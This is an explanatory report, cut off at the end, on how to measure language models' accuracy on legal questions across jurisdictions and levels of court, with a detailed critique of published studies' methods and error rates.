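# Measuring how reliably AI language models handle the law of different courts and countries

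## Why a model's legal accuracy can change from one legal system to another

Many people now ask large language models, which are programs that generate text, about evictions, dismissals, custody and traffic fines. The right answer usually depends on which jurisdiction the person lives in. A jurisdiction is a place or court system with its own binding law, such as California, Scotland or Taiwan. An accuracy gap exists when a model answers questions about one jurisdiction more accurately than comparable questions about another. These gaps matter most for self-represented litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer, because it is hard for them to notice when a fluent answer is wrong or describes another jurisdiction's law.

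### Courts, precedents and codes

Most countries rank their courts. According to U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure*, the United States has 94 federal district courts that hold trials, 13 courts of appeals that check whether the trial courts applied the law correctly, and one Supreme Court above them all. Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a region, called a circuit. The thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears cases on certain subjects, such as patents.

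In common-law systems such as that of the United States, past court decisions (precedents) bind some later courts but not others. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025) explains the rules to law students. A decision binds lower courts within the deciding court's territory. For example, a Sixth Circuit ruling binds a federal district court in Ohio but not one in North Carolina, which is in the Fourth Circuit. A district court's decision binds no other court, though another judge may find its reasoning persuasive. Courts of appeals also follow their own earlier decisions unless they have a better reason to depart from them than disagreement.

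US states run their own court systems, and federal district and circuit courts do not bind them. The US Supreme Court's rulings on federal law bind both state and federal courts. Court names can also mislead, since the Court of Appeals is an intermediate court in Virginia but the highest court in New York. A model can therefore state a rule correctly but attribute it to the wrong court, misleading the reader about whether the rule is binding.

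In civil-law systems, such as those of France, Germany and Brazil, written codes are the main source of law. Common-law places have codes too (California has a Family Code and a Penal Code), and some civil-law countries have never codified their law. According to Stanford University Press' *The Civil Law Tradition*, the difference between the two systems lies in how central the codes are. Vogenauer (2012), in *Precedent, Rule of*, reports that continental European courts usually follow precedents in practice, so Wayne overstates the difference in writing that civil-law judges tackle each case anew. These courts mostly have no legal duty to follow precedents, with exceptions such as the rulings of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which a statute makes binding.

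Precedent is also gaining weight in civil-law countries, but in different ways. *The Emergence of Binding Precedent in Brazil, China, France and Sweden* (Barioni, Fauvarque-Cosson and colleagues, 2023) describes how China's Supreme People's Court formally recognises selected cases, including some from lower courts, while France's Cour de cassation marks its important judgments with a letter. In France and Sweden, lower-court rulings have no guiding function. Test designers have to account for these differences, because questions about case citations test knowledge that is central to English law but more marginal in Sweden, where a lawyer might start from the statute.

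### How a model acquires legal knowledge

Developers train a language model on a huge body of text. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) describes the trained model for lawyers as a function that maps a prompt to a response. The model builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens given all the previous ones. Training fits that distribution to the text.

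On its own, a language model answers a legal question by predicting probable text, without consulting a statute book. The correct answer becomes probable if thousands of web pages, judgments and law-firm blogs repeat the rule in similar words. If only a handful of pages mention it, text resembling a better-documented rule may be more probable, and the model produces a hallucination, a statement about the law that does not match the actual law. Some products reduce this problem through retrieval, which means searching for legal texts and giving them to the model before it answers.

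Some legal systems have more publicly available text than others. American case law is in the public domain, and Dahl and colleagues note that developers have trained models on it. France began opening all its judgments to the public only in October 2021, and in stages. Scarce text is a plausible cause of accuracy gaps, but this still needs to be tested. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, suggest it as an explanation for smaller jurisdictions, but they could not check it because they had no access to the training data of the models they tested.

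### Covariate shift and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers have a general vocabulary for a model that meets different cases in use from those in its training or testing. Let *x* stand for an input, here a legal question, and *y* for its correct answer. A set of questions and answers has a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the frequency of each pairing. Distribution shift occurs when this joint distribution differs between training or testing on one side and use on the other. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call it dataset shift and break the distribution into two factors:

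p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x)

In covariate shift, the distribution of questions, p(x), changes, but how answers depend on questions, p(y | x), does not. This happens when a model is tested on bar-exam problems about contracts and then used for parking fines. In concept shift, p(x) stays the same but p(y | x) changes, so the same question has a different correct answer. A textbook chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, illustrates concept shift with the names for soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States.

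Law routinely produces concept shift, because the same facts can require different answers under different rules. In a scenario that Curran and colleagues used, a landlord still holds a tenant's deposit 45 days after the tenant moved out. The landlord is late in California, where the Civil Code allows 21 days, but would be in time under a statute that allowed 60. Answers can also differ under a single federal rule, because courts of appeals do not bind each other. If the Fourth and Sixth Circuits read a rule differently, district judges in North Carolina and Ohio must decide identical cases differently until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict.

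Whether a move between jurisdictions counts as covariate or concept shift depends on what the question contains. Write *f* for the facts and *j* for the jurisdiction. If the question states both, then x = (f, j). Assuming the law is settled, each pair has one correct answer, and a change from Californian to Scottish users only changes which pairs come up. That is covariate shift. If the question gives the facts alone, the correct answer depends on who is asking:

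p(y | f) = the sum of p(j | f) over all jurisdictions *j* where *y* is correct

A different mix of users changes p(j | f), and so changes the probability that a given answer is right. That is concept shift.

The formula also limits accuracy. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask the deposit question live under the 21-day rule and 30% under the imaginary 60-day rule, and that nothing in their wording indicates where they live. A model that always gives a single answer can be right at most 70% of the time, however good its training. A model can exceed that limit only by requesting the tenant's location or giving an answer for each place. A test question that omits the place may therefore have no single right answer, and marking it against American law partly measures how well the model defaults to American law when the questioner is American.

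Stating the place is the obvious fix, but it makes the shift harder to quantify. Concept shift is usually measured by comparing the correct answers to the same input in two distributions, then averaging over inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this measure breaks down when some inputs occur in only one of the distributions. Questions containing "in Scotland" never occur in a purely Californian set, so there are no matching Californian questions to compare them with. Chen and Xia instead pair each input with nearby inputs from the other distribution and compare answers across the pairs. They tested this method on enzyme data and images rather than law. A researcher who gives a model the same facts for two different cities is pairing inputs by hand in a similar way, but to compare the model's accuracy rather than the laws.

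The type of shift also determines what a tester can fix afterwards. Under covariate shift, a tester can reweight the old questions, counting each in proportion to how much more often it occurs in use than in the test. *Environment and Distribution Shift* applies this correction to training data and notes that an input of a kind that never appeared in the old data would need an infinite weight. Reweighting a test made up only of American questions therefore can't produce an estimate for Scotland. Concept shift is harder to fix, because the old answers are wrong for the new setting and someone has to write new ones. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought the two shifts rarely occurred together, and in 2012 they considered that case impossible to solve. In law, the two usually occur together when questions don't name the place, because users in Taiwan ask about different things from users in Texas,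 and the questions they share often have different answers.

### How an average hides a gap

Overall accuracy on a test that covers several jurisdictions is a weighted average,

A = Σ w_j · A_j

where w_j is the share of questions from jurisdiction *j* and A_j is the model's accuracy on them. The weights come from whoever assembled the test, and they need not resemble the mix of people who will use the model.

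In the following table, which uses invented numbers, 90% of the test questions concern US law, but only 30% of the users ask about it.

| | Accuracy on US questions | Accuracy elsewhere | Score on the test | Accuracy for the users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 87% | 69% |
| Model B | 84% | 80% | 83.6% | 81.2% |

Model A's test score is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87. For the users, the same model scores 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69. The score drops only because the weights differ between the two columns. The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. A buyer who goes by the test score picks Model A, which scores 12 points lower than Model B for these users.

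If the testers publish accuracy for each jurisdiction, any reader can recalculate the overall average with different weights. This assumes that the test questions for each jurisdiction resemble the ones people there ask, and that the categories are narrow enough. "Elsewhere" is itself an average, so a score of 60% could combine 85% in England with 35% in Kenya.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, complements the average. In the table it is 60% for Model A and 80% for Model B. The measure is familiar from work on distribution shift outside law, notably *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which assembles ten datasets drawn from distinct domains, such as different hospitals, wildlife cameras or parts of the world. *WILDS* treats both training and test data as weighted mixtures of domains, which is the same arithmetic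 as the weighted average above.

One of Koh and colleagues' tasks is to sort satellite images into 62 categories of building and land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and the dataset has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Accuracy was 55.3% on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa, the worst region, which Koh and colleagues use as the main score for the task.

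WILDS is a useful parallel for small jurisdictions, but it is not evidence that every shift produces a gap, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where accuracy fell substantially. They also list datasets where it did not, including one on criminal possession of weapons across different locations. A difference between jurisdictions is a reason to measure a model's accuracy in each, but it does not show that accuracy will differ.

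Worst-group accuracy also becomes statistically unreliable when there are many groups and few questions in each. If a model is exactly 80% accurate in each of the 50 US states and a test has 20 questions per state, there is about a four-in-five probability that the model will score 60% or lower in at least one state by chance. Someone who looks only at the lowest score would then report a gap of at least 20 points that does not exist. For a dataset of product reviews with thousands of reviewers, Koh and colleagues instead used the tenth percentile of accuracy across reviewers, and testers with many small jurisdictions could do the same. Testers should report the number of questions alongside whichever figure they use.

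### Four claims that need separate evidence

Four claims about legal accuracy are distinct, though people often conflate them: that models do worse on lower courts, on smaller jurisdictions, on law outside the United States, and on civil-law systems. A court or jurisdiction can fit some of these categories and not others. Wyoming is small, but it is an American common-law state. Germany is a large, foreign, civil-law country. Louisiana is the only American state with a civil-law system. The federal trial court in Los Angeles is at the bottom of its hierarchy but in the country's most populous state.

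To support the claim about lower courts, a researcher has to ask the same kinds of question about cases from each level of one court system. Dahl and colleagues did this for the US federal courts and found that models made the most errors on district court cases. This result does not apply to France or Sweden, where lower-court rulings play a different role and a model's ignorance of them would do less harm.

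Testing the claim about smaller jurisdictions requires comparing places that differ in size but share a country, a language and a legal family. American states are the obvious candidates. The test also requires a definition of "smaller", because the order of jurisdictions can change depending on whether they are ranked by population, number of published judgments or prominence in online text.

A comparison of models' accuracy on U.S. law and on the law of other countries needs to keep everything else as similar as possible. Curran and colleagues found more errors for London and Sydney than for Los Angeles. All three cities are English-speaking and use common law, which makes the effect of jurisdiction easier to isolate, but the results don't extend to civil law. Curran and colleagues tested models from late 2024, and Dahl and colleagues tested models from 2023, so neither set of error rates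 describes current systems.

The effect of a civil-law system on a model's accuracy is the hardest to isolate. Texas and Germany differ in language, in the amount of text available for training and in the role of past cases. A lower score on German questions could come from any of these differences, or from a badly translated test.

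## Measuring accuracy across levels of court within one country

Dahl and colleagues' comparison of US federal courts remains the usual source for the claim that models do worse on lower courts. It tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Its design is a good template, but part of the gap it found between court levels comes from the questions rather than the models' legal knowledge.

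### Drawing the cases

Dahl and colleagues sampled from all the cases in three reporters, the volumes that publish court decisions: the *U.S. Reports* for the Supreme Court, the *Federal Reporter* for the courts of appeals and the *Federal Supplement* for the district courts. They first divided the cases into groups, called strata, by year for the Supreme Court, by circuit and year for the courts of appeals, and by state and year for the district courts. They then drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of court, sampling from every stratum so that none was left out.

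Without strata, the sample would include more cases from the busiest courts and years. But with strata, the averages describe an even spread of times and places rather than the cases that lawyers look up most. The periods also differ by level of court, with Supreme Court cases running from 1794 to 2015, appeals cases from 1895 to 2019 and district cases from 1932 to 2019.

### Fourteen questions about a case

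Dahl and colleagues then wrote fourteen tasks at three levels of difficulty. The answers to the easy tasks appear at the top of a decision, the moderate tasks require some knowledge of its text, and most of the hard tasks require a summary of its substance.

| Grade | What the model had to supply | Levels tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Whether the case exists; which court decided it; its citation (volume, reporter and page); who wrote the opinion | All three |
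| Moderate | A quotation from the opinion; a precedent it cites | All three |
| Moderate | Whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below | Supreme Court and appeals |
| Moderate | The year in which a later decision overruled the case | Supreme Court |
| High | Whether two cases agree | Supreme Court |
| High | The facts; how the case reached the court; what happened to it afterwards; the core legal question; the central holding (the rule the case stands for) | All three, 100 cases each |

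Each model answered most questions both cold and after seeing three worked examples. The whole experiment took more than 800,000 queries.

### Checking answers against a record

Nine of the tasks have answers in existing databases, such as the Caselaw Access Project's collection of US decisions. For these, Dahl and colleagues used reference-based checking, which compares the model's answer with the recorded one. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero, so that it gave its most probable answer. The error rate is then

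error rate = (answers that conflict with the record) / (questions asked)

A question the model declines to answer does not count as an error under this rule but stays in the denominator, so a model can lower its error rate by declining more often, without answering any more questions correctly.

### Checking answers for contradictions

No database holds a short statement of the central holding of every federal case. For the remaining five tasks, Dahl and colleagues asked the model each question twice at temperature one, a setting at which answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. For example, a model asked about a nineteenth-century insurance case said in one answer that the holding limited an insurer's liability to a ship's actual value, and in the other that it concerned when a foreign insurer could sue in federal court. At most one of these can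 be the central holding. On 100 queries, GPT-4 agreed with two human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

Two contradictory answers can't both be right, but a model that gives the same false holding twice passes the check, so the method yields only a lower bound on error. When asked what happened to a case after the Supreme Court's decision, GPT-4 tended to answer that the litigation ended there, although the Court sends many cases back to lower courts. Yet GPT-4 contradicted itself on only 8% of these questions.

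Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, show how loose the bound can be. They took 300 of the central-holding answers, one per case, and looked up each case in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The contradiction check had flagged 185 of the answers and passed 115, but only 42 of the 300 turned out to be correct. Even if all 42 were among those that passed, at least 73 of the 115 self-consistent answers, or 63%, were wrong. (The sample deliberately favoured unflagged answers, so 42 in 300 does not estimate overall accuracy.)

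The contradiction rate can exceed the share of false answers, because a contradiction shows only that at least one of the two answers is false. Suppose a model is right half the time on every question and never gives the same wrong answer twice. Both answers are then right on 25% of the questions, and the model contradicts itself on the other 75%, although only 50% of its answers are false. The share of false answers must, however, be at least half the contradiction rate. GPT-4 contradicted itself on 60% of questions about Supreme Court holdings, so at least 30% of its answers were false. The Westlaw check suggests that the true share was much higher.

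### How much of the gradient comes from the tasks

Across the reference-based questions, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. All four models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on district court cases.

These averages include the task of naming the court that decided a case, which gets harder at lower levels regardless of what the model knows. The question includes the case's citation, and the reporter cited (the series that published the decision) reveals the level of court. A random guess among the courts at that level would be right 100% of the time for the Supreme Court, about 8% for the 13 appeals courts and about 1% for the 94 district courts. Dahl and colleagues expected this effect but kept the task in the pooled figures.

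The next table gives GPT-4's results, when it was shown worked examples, on the six reference-based tasks that all three court levels share. The rates of wrong and right answers do not always add up to 100% because GPT-4 declined some questions. The last two rows are simple averages of the published rates.

| Task | Wrong: Supreme Court | Wrong: appeals | Wrong: district | Right: Supreme Court | Right: appeals | Right: district |
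| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | 18% | 13% | 5% | 82% | 87% | 95% |
| Court | 0% | 49% | 83% | 100% | 51% | 17% |
| Citation | 69% | 47% | 27% | 14% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Author | 80% | 96% | 92% | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| Quotation | 85% | 64% | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cited precedent | 83% | 96% | 93% | 17% | 4% | 7% |
| Average | 56% | 61% | 62% | 39% | 24% | 21% |
| Average without Court | 67% | 63% | 58% | 26% | 19% | 22% |

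Without the Court task, GPT-4's error gradient reverses, with the fewest errors on district cases. This reflects how often GPT-4 declined to answer, not better knowledge of district cases. It declined to give a citation for 18% of Supreme Court cases, 53% of appeals cases and 73% of district cases, so its errors fell while its correct answers almost disappeared. It produced essentially no correct quotations at any level, so the differences in that row only reflect how often it declined. Dahl and colleagues say that abstentions are generally rare and do not substantively affect the findings, which is true of most tasks but not of GPT-4 on the citation and quotation tasks.

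The existence task has a different flaw. All the cases in it were real, so a model that always answers "yes" gets full marks. Dahl and colleagues therefore ran a supplementary test with invented cases, in which GPT-3.5 accepted 66% of the fake Supreme Court cases and 97% of the fake district cases. A fairer score is the percentage of real cases a model accepts minus the percentage of fakes it accepts. Without worked examples, GPT-3.5 scores 34 points for the Supreme Court, 20 for appeals courts and 3 for district courts. In the same order, the scores are 78, 30 and 28 for PaLM 2, 80, 73 and 76 for GPT-4, and 70, 84 and 76 for Llama 2. Only GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were much better at telling real cases from fakes for the Supreme Court than for the lower courts.

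On the three remaining tasks (citation, author and precedent), GPT-4 was right for 14% to 20% of Supreme Court cases and at most 8% of cases at either lower level, though on two of the tasks it did slightly better on district courts than on courts of appeals. The author task is also somewhat easier for the Supreme Court, because far fewer people have served on it than on the lower federal courts. The other models show a similar pattern. Without the Court task, their average error rates for the Supreme Court, courts of appeals and district courts are 68%, 78% and 77% for GPT-3.5, 73%, 80% and 80% for PaLM 2, and 96%, 100% and 100% for Llama 2.

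The tasks scored by checking for contradictions offer some support. GPT-4 contradicted itself on 44% of questions about Supreme Court cases, 70% about appeals court cases and 69% about district court cases. The other three models show no clear order across court levels. With only 100 cases per level, a difference of less than about 14 points on any single task could easily be due to chance.

Uneven coverage also distorts the pooled figures, because not every task includes every level of court. When asked whether a court affirmed or reversed, GPT-4 was wrong 45% of the time for the Supreme Court and 50% for the courts of appeals, little better than random guessing. Including this task still lowers GPT-4's average error for the courts of appeals from 61% to 59%, because it did worse on the other tasks. The district courts' average is not lowered in this way because the task did not cover them.

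So the Supreme Court's lead holds, at least for most tasks and models, but the ranking of appeals courts above district courts does not. If anything, the sample understates the lead, because it includes many very old Supreme Court cases, which were among the hardest for the models. GPT-4 also accepted false premises less often for Supreme Court cases. When Dahl and colleagues asked it what a judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote, it accepted the premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases.

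### Prominence, age and circuit

Comparisons within the Supreme Court avoid most of these problems, because every case comes from the same court and most tasks have the same range of possible answers. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Court's cases by PageRank, a score that is high for cases cited by other much-cited cases. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply above about the 90th percentile. A test built on famous cases will therefore overstate a model's accuracy even on other Supreme Court cases. Dahl and colleagues did not match Supreme Court cases with equally prominent lower-court cases, so models' higher accuracy on Supreme Court cases might simply reflect how famous those cases are.

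Errors were also most common on the Court's oldest and newest cases and least common on those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice. Errors on new cases are more serious for a lawyer, who needs to know whether a recent decision has changed the rule.

Among the courts of appeals, models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and on the Second, Third and First Circuits in the Northeast. They tended to do worse on circuits in the middle of the country and, unexpectedly, worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential. Dahl and colleagues do not explain why. This comparison used only cases after 1981 so that the newest circuit could be included on equal terms.

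The circuit results also pool all the tasks, including the one that asks for the name of the court. A model that answers "Ninth Circuit" whenever it is unsure will score well on Ninth Circuit cases even if it has no information about them. Dahl and colleagues found in their calibration work that models overused the best-known answers on this task. The ranking of circuits may therefore partly reflect which names the models gave most often, and recalculating it without the Court task would show how much. The results by state, where New York, Hawaii and Idaho did well, call for similar caution because Hawaii and Idaho have one district court each, so a model that gets the state right also gets the court right.

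### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-level comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Recent writing still relies on the original figures. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) cites them for the difference between courts, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites the 58%. The gradient was found in four models from 2023, and it is unknown whether current models show it.

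Repeating the study would be fairly easy because Dahl and colleagues released a test set of their questions and answers, although newer models may have trained on it. A repeat should use the same tasks for every level of court and report right, wrong and declined answers separately. The Court question should offer the same number of options each time, say four. The repeat should also mix real cases with invented ones and compare the levels on cases from the same years.

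In a newer, related study, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight successive default versions of ChatGPT 92 prompts for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations were false for GPT-3.5, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the citation. The models also chose which cases to cite. GPT-3.5 mostly chose landmark cases, and the median case it cited had more than 500 citations, while the median for GPT-4o went as low as 105. A model could therefore have a low rate of false citations on this test and still be unreliable on a district court case that someone else picks.

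*HalluHard* (2026), a test built from long conversations, reports hallucination rates on legal cases of 33.5% for the "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 and 44.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, but does not break these rates down by level of court. *CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal claims, uses Supreme Court cases as its evidence, so it cannot show whether models are less accurate on lower courts. Recalling who wrote a decision is still hard for models, at least outside the United States. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, three of the ten hardest open questions asked for the name of the judge who wrote a particular ruling.

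The closest recent measurement compares levels of government rather than courts. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services and rules in the United States, Canada and Australia. The questions came from 576 official web pages, 192 each for federal, state or provincial, and local government. Every question had eight options, so the number of possible wrong answers was the same at each level, whereas the Court task had more of them for district cases. Average accuracy was 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones.

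Models vary widely around this average. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on federal ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.9 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A model therefore does not necessarily do worse on local questions, at least when it can search. Local questions might also be harder in themselves. Five people with unlimited time and a search engine averaged 92.67% on a sample of 150 questions, but Liu, Zhong and colleagues do not break that score down by level, which would have helped to show whether local questions are harder.

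### Unpublished decisions, state trial courts and local rules

Dahl and colleagues' sample includes only decisions from the three reporters, and none from state courts. The *Federal Supplement* prints only a selection of district court rulings, so the typical district court ruling is probably more obscure than the ones they tested. LLRX suggests that training data contain few opinions from state trial courts in smaller jurisdictions. This scarcity could cause errors, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

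These decisions are also harder for testers to check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson extracted 27,949 distinct citations from briefs filed in the federal courts of appeals before 2022. CourtListener, a free database of US decisions, had no match for 2,854 of them, mostly citations that use Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. When they asked models to find false citations, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of the genuine citations missing from CourtListener, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Testers who treat a missing record as proof that a citation is invented will make the same mistake, most often with the least accessible decisions. Missing citations therefore need either a second check in a commercial database or a separate category in the results.

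Local ordinances govern zoning, noise, business licences and much of housing, but their text is scattered across websites that don't allow bulk downloads. In *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026) collected the codes of 9,239 US cities and counties. Testers could build an accuracy test from this collection, stratified by state and town size as Dahl and colleagues stratified cases by circuit and year.

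Researchers have studied court rules less, though these set deadlines, fees and the form of documents. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) gave models the exam for advocates who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Their answers left out relevant Supreme Court Rules or cited them incorrectly, gave wrong order numbers and in one instance misstated a court fee. The study excluded the drafting paper from its scores because models broke the formal requirements so often that layout errors would have outweighed everything else. If someone filed without a lawyer, these errors could get their document rejected.

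## Comparing places by asking about the same facts

Court levels within one country share a legal system, so a tester can ask the same kinds of question about all of them. Comparing countries is harder. If a model scores 80% on one country's law exam and 65% on another's, the scores alone don't show whether the model knows less about the second country's law or the second exam is harder.

Comparative lawyers faced a similar problem long before language models existed. Their dominant approach, functionalism, compares how legal systems solve the same practical problem.

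### Functionalism

Michaels (2006), in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*, argues that there are many functional methods, which share some elements. Functionalists compare how legal systems respond to similar real situations, and pay less attention to doctrine. They treat two legal institutions as comparable if they serve the same function, even if their doctrines differ.

The encyclopedia entry *Comparative Law* gives an example from contract law. Common-law systems require consideration, meaning each side must give or promise something in return, while German law has requirements about the form of a contract. Both kinds of rule can discourage people from rushing into contracts and provide evidence that a promise was serious. A test question about whether someone must keep a promise made on impulse has an answer in both systems, whereas a question about consideration would make little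 sense in German law.

A tester can write one set of facts and ask the model how each place's law would decide the case. Unlike separate national exams, this keeps the mix of topics the same across places.

Matching tasks by name is a weaker method than asking about the same facts. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a comparison of models on court records from six legal systems, warns that one task name can cover different legal tasks in different countries. Accuracy on tasks with the same name varied by up to 14 percentage points depending on the level of the court.

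Matching laws by purpose has limits too. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) compares the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, with Saudi Arabia's. When asked for the article that contains a rule, three models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the GDPR and 6.5% to 40% on the Saudi law. But this test measures memory for article numbers, and someone who wants to know whether a shop may keep their phone number mainly needs the rule.

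In *Conceptual Comparisons*, Brand criticizes functionalism and attributes its dominance to a lack of alternatives. Other critics object that law expresses a society's culture and can't be reduced to its functions. The most relevant weakness for testers is the premise that all societies face essentially the same problems. For example, a question about how long a landlord may keep a deposit assumes that the landlord holds it, so it fits badly where the law requires a third party to hold the deposit. Testers can reduce this bias by collecting problems from every place in the comparison.

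### One hundred problems in three cities

Curran and colleagues applied functionalism to language models. They chose posts from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal problems, taking 25 each about housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They rewrote each post as one or two sentences of facts and a question, and removed terms that gave away the location, such as "DMV", the American office that issues driving licences. They did not add problems from British or Australian forums.

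They then set each scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and gave it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Each model answered each question ten times, and the researchers graded only its most frequent response. Responses that recurred more often were less likely to contain errors. This left 900 responses to grade, 300 per city.

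Two lawyers on the research team looked up each cited provision and compared it with the model's summary. They counted a slightly wrong subsection as a minor error and a summary that was wrong in essential respects as a major one. They did not grade the answer itself, so the error rates don't measure how often a model gave wrong advice.

Both lawyers graded a shared sample of 216 responses. On the 201 of these that cited a law, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

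κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both lawyers used the labels in their overall proportions, chance agreement would be about 36%, so a kappa of 0.66 means they agreed on about 78% of the responses. Random disagreement of this size would not create a gap between cities, but grading one city more strictly would. The lawyers couldn't grade blind because they had to know the city to look up the law.

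| | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | "No law" | Error rate | Major error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 | 45% | 24% |
| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 | 61% | 46% |

The gap was wider for major errors, which were almost twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles. Only 0.5% of responses cited a law that did not exist. In the other errors, models cited non-existent provisions of real laws or gave wrong summaries.

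### Could the gap be due to chance?

Curran and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if place made no difference. There were 136 errors for Los Angeles, 164 for London and 183 for Sydney, or 483 in total. Without an effect of place, each city would be expected to have 161 errors and 139 responses without one. The squared differences from 161 are 625, 9 and 484, which add up to 1,118. The differences from 139 are the same size, so

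χ² = 1118/161 + 1118/139 = 14.99

For three places, the probability of a value at least this high by chance is e^(−χ²/2), or about 0.06%.

However, the test treats all 900 responses as independent, although three models answered every question and all three cited the same law about 40% of the time. In the extreme case where the models always failed together, there would be only 100 independent responses per city. Chi-square would then fall by two-thirds to 5.0, and the probability would rise to about 8%. For major errors, chi-square would fall from 32.07 to 10.7, and the probability would still be only about 0.5%.

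The ranking of London above Sydney is less certain than the lead of Los Angeles. Even if all responses were independent, a 6-point difference in the overall error rate could easily be due to chance. Because every scenario appears in all three cities, a better analysis would compare each scenario's results across the cities. This would remove the variation that comes from some scenarios being harder than others.

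### Counting "no law applies"

The prompt allowed models to answer that no written law applied, and 86 of the 900 responses did so. Curran and colleagues included these responses in the total but did not count them as errors, which is how Dahl and colleagues treated declined answers. Giving this answer therefore lowers a model's error rate even where a law did apply.

Without these responses, the error rates rise to 50% (136/274) for Los Angeles, 61% (164/269) for London and 68% (183/271) for Sydney, and chi-square increases to about 18.5. If every "no law" response were wrong, the rates would be 54%, 65% and 71%. The order of the cities is the same in each case.

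The comparison between models is much more sensitive to this choice. Gemini gave 75 of the 86 "no law" responses. With them in the denominator, its error rate is 53%, close to GPT-4o's 52% and Claude's 56%. Without them, Gemini's rate is 71%, GPT-4o's is 54% and Claude's is still 56%. Testers should check whether each "no law" response is correct and count it as right or wrong, like any other response.

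### Federal and state law in Australia

The gap between cities also depends on the area of law. The next table gives the error rate for each area, with the major error rate in brackets. Each cell covers 75 responses, so the margin of error for the overall rate is about 9 to 11 points.

| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime and traffic | 41% (11%) | 55% (37%) | 68% (52%) |
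| Family | 43% (28%) | 55% (37%) | 56% (37%) |
| Housing | 55% (29%) | 61% (41%) | 79% (61%) |
| Employment | 43% (28%) | 48% (33%) | 41% (33%) |

These are the published rates, but the headings for minor and major errors in the paper's table of counts appear to be swapped. For housing in Sydney, the table lists 46 minor and 13 major errors, yet its major error rate of 61% is 46/75. The "minor" column also adds up to 72, 112 and 138 for the three cities, which match the major error totals in the paper's main results.

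Sydney has the highest error rate in every area except employment, where it has the lowest. Curran and colleagues point to the difference between federal and state law. Models most often cited the Fair Work Act 2009, a federal law that applies across Australia, and 39% of the 33 responses that cited it contained errors. All 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act 2010, which applies only in Sydney's state of New South Wales, contained errors.

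This contrast also compares employment with housing, and models did worse on housing everywhere, by 12 points in Los Angeles, 13 in London and 37 in Sydney. The topic could therefore account for about a third of the difference in Sydney, and the federal–state divide plausibly explains much of the rest. Family law fits that explanation less well, because it is also mostly federal in Australia but had an error rate of 56%. A cleaner test would use the same housing scenarios in several Australian states of different sizes.

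The law is also organised differently in these cities. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Four California codes accounted for 57% of the Los Angeles citations, while the four most-cited laws for London accounted for 25%. English law may therefore be harder to cite correctly, even for a model that has seen as much text about it as about California law. The comparison should include that difficulty if the aim is to predict what users will get, but it makes the gap a poor measure of how much a model has learned about each place.

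### A citation that was correct when the model gave it

Laws can also change between the test and the grading. In Curran and colleagues' deposit scenario, a model correctly gave California's 21-day limit and cited section 1950.5(g)(1) of the Civil Code. The graders found the rule at (h)(1) and recorded a minor error.

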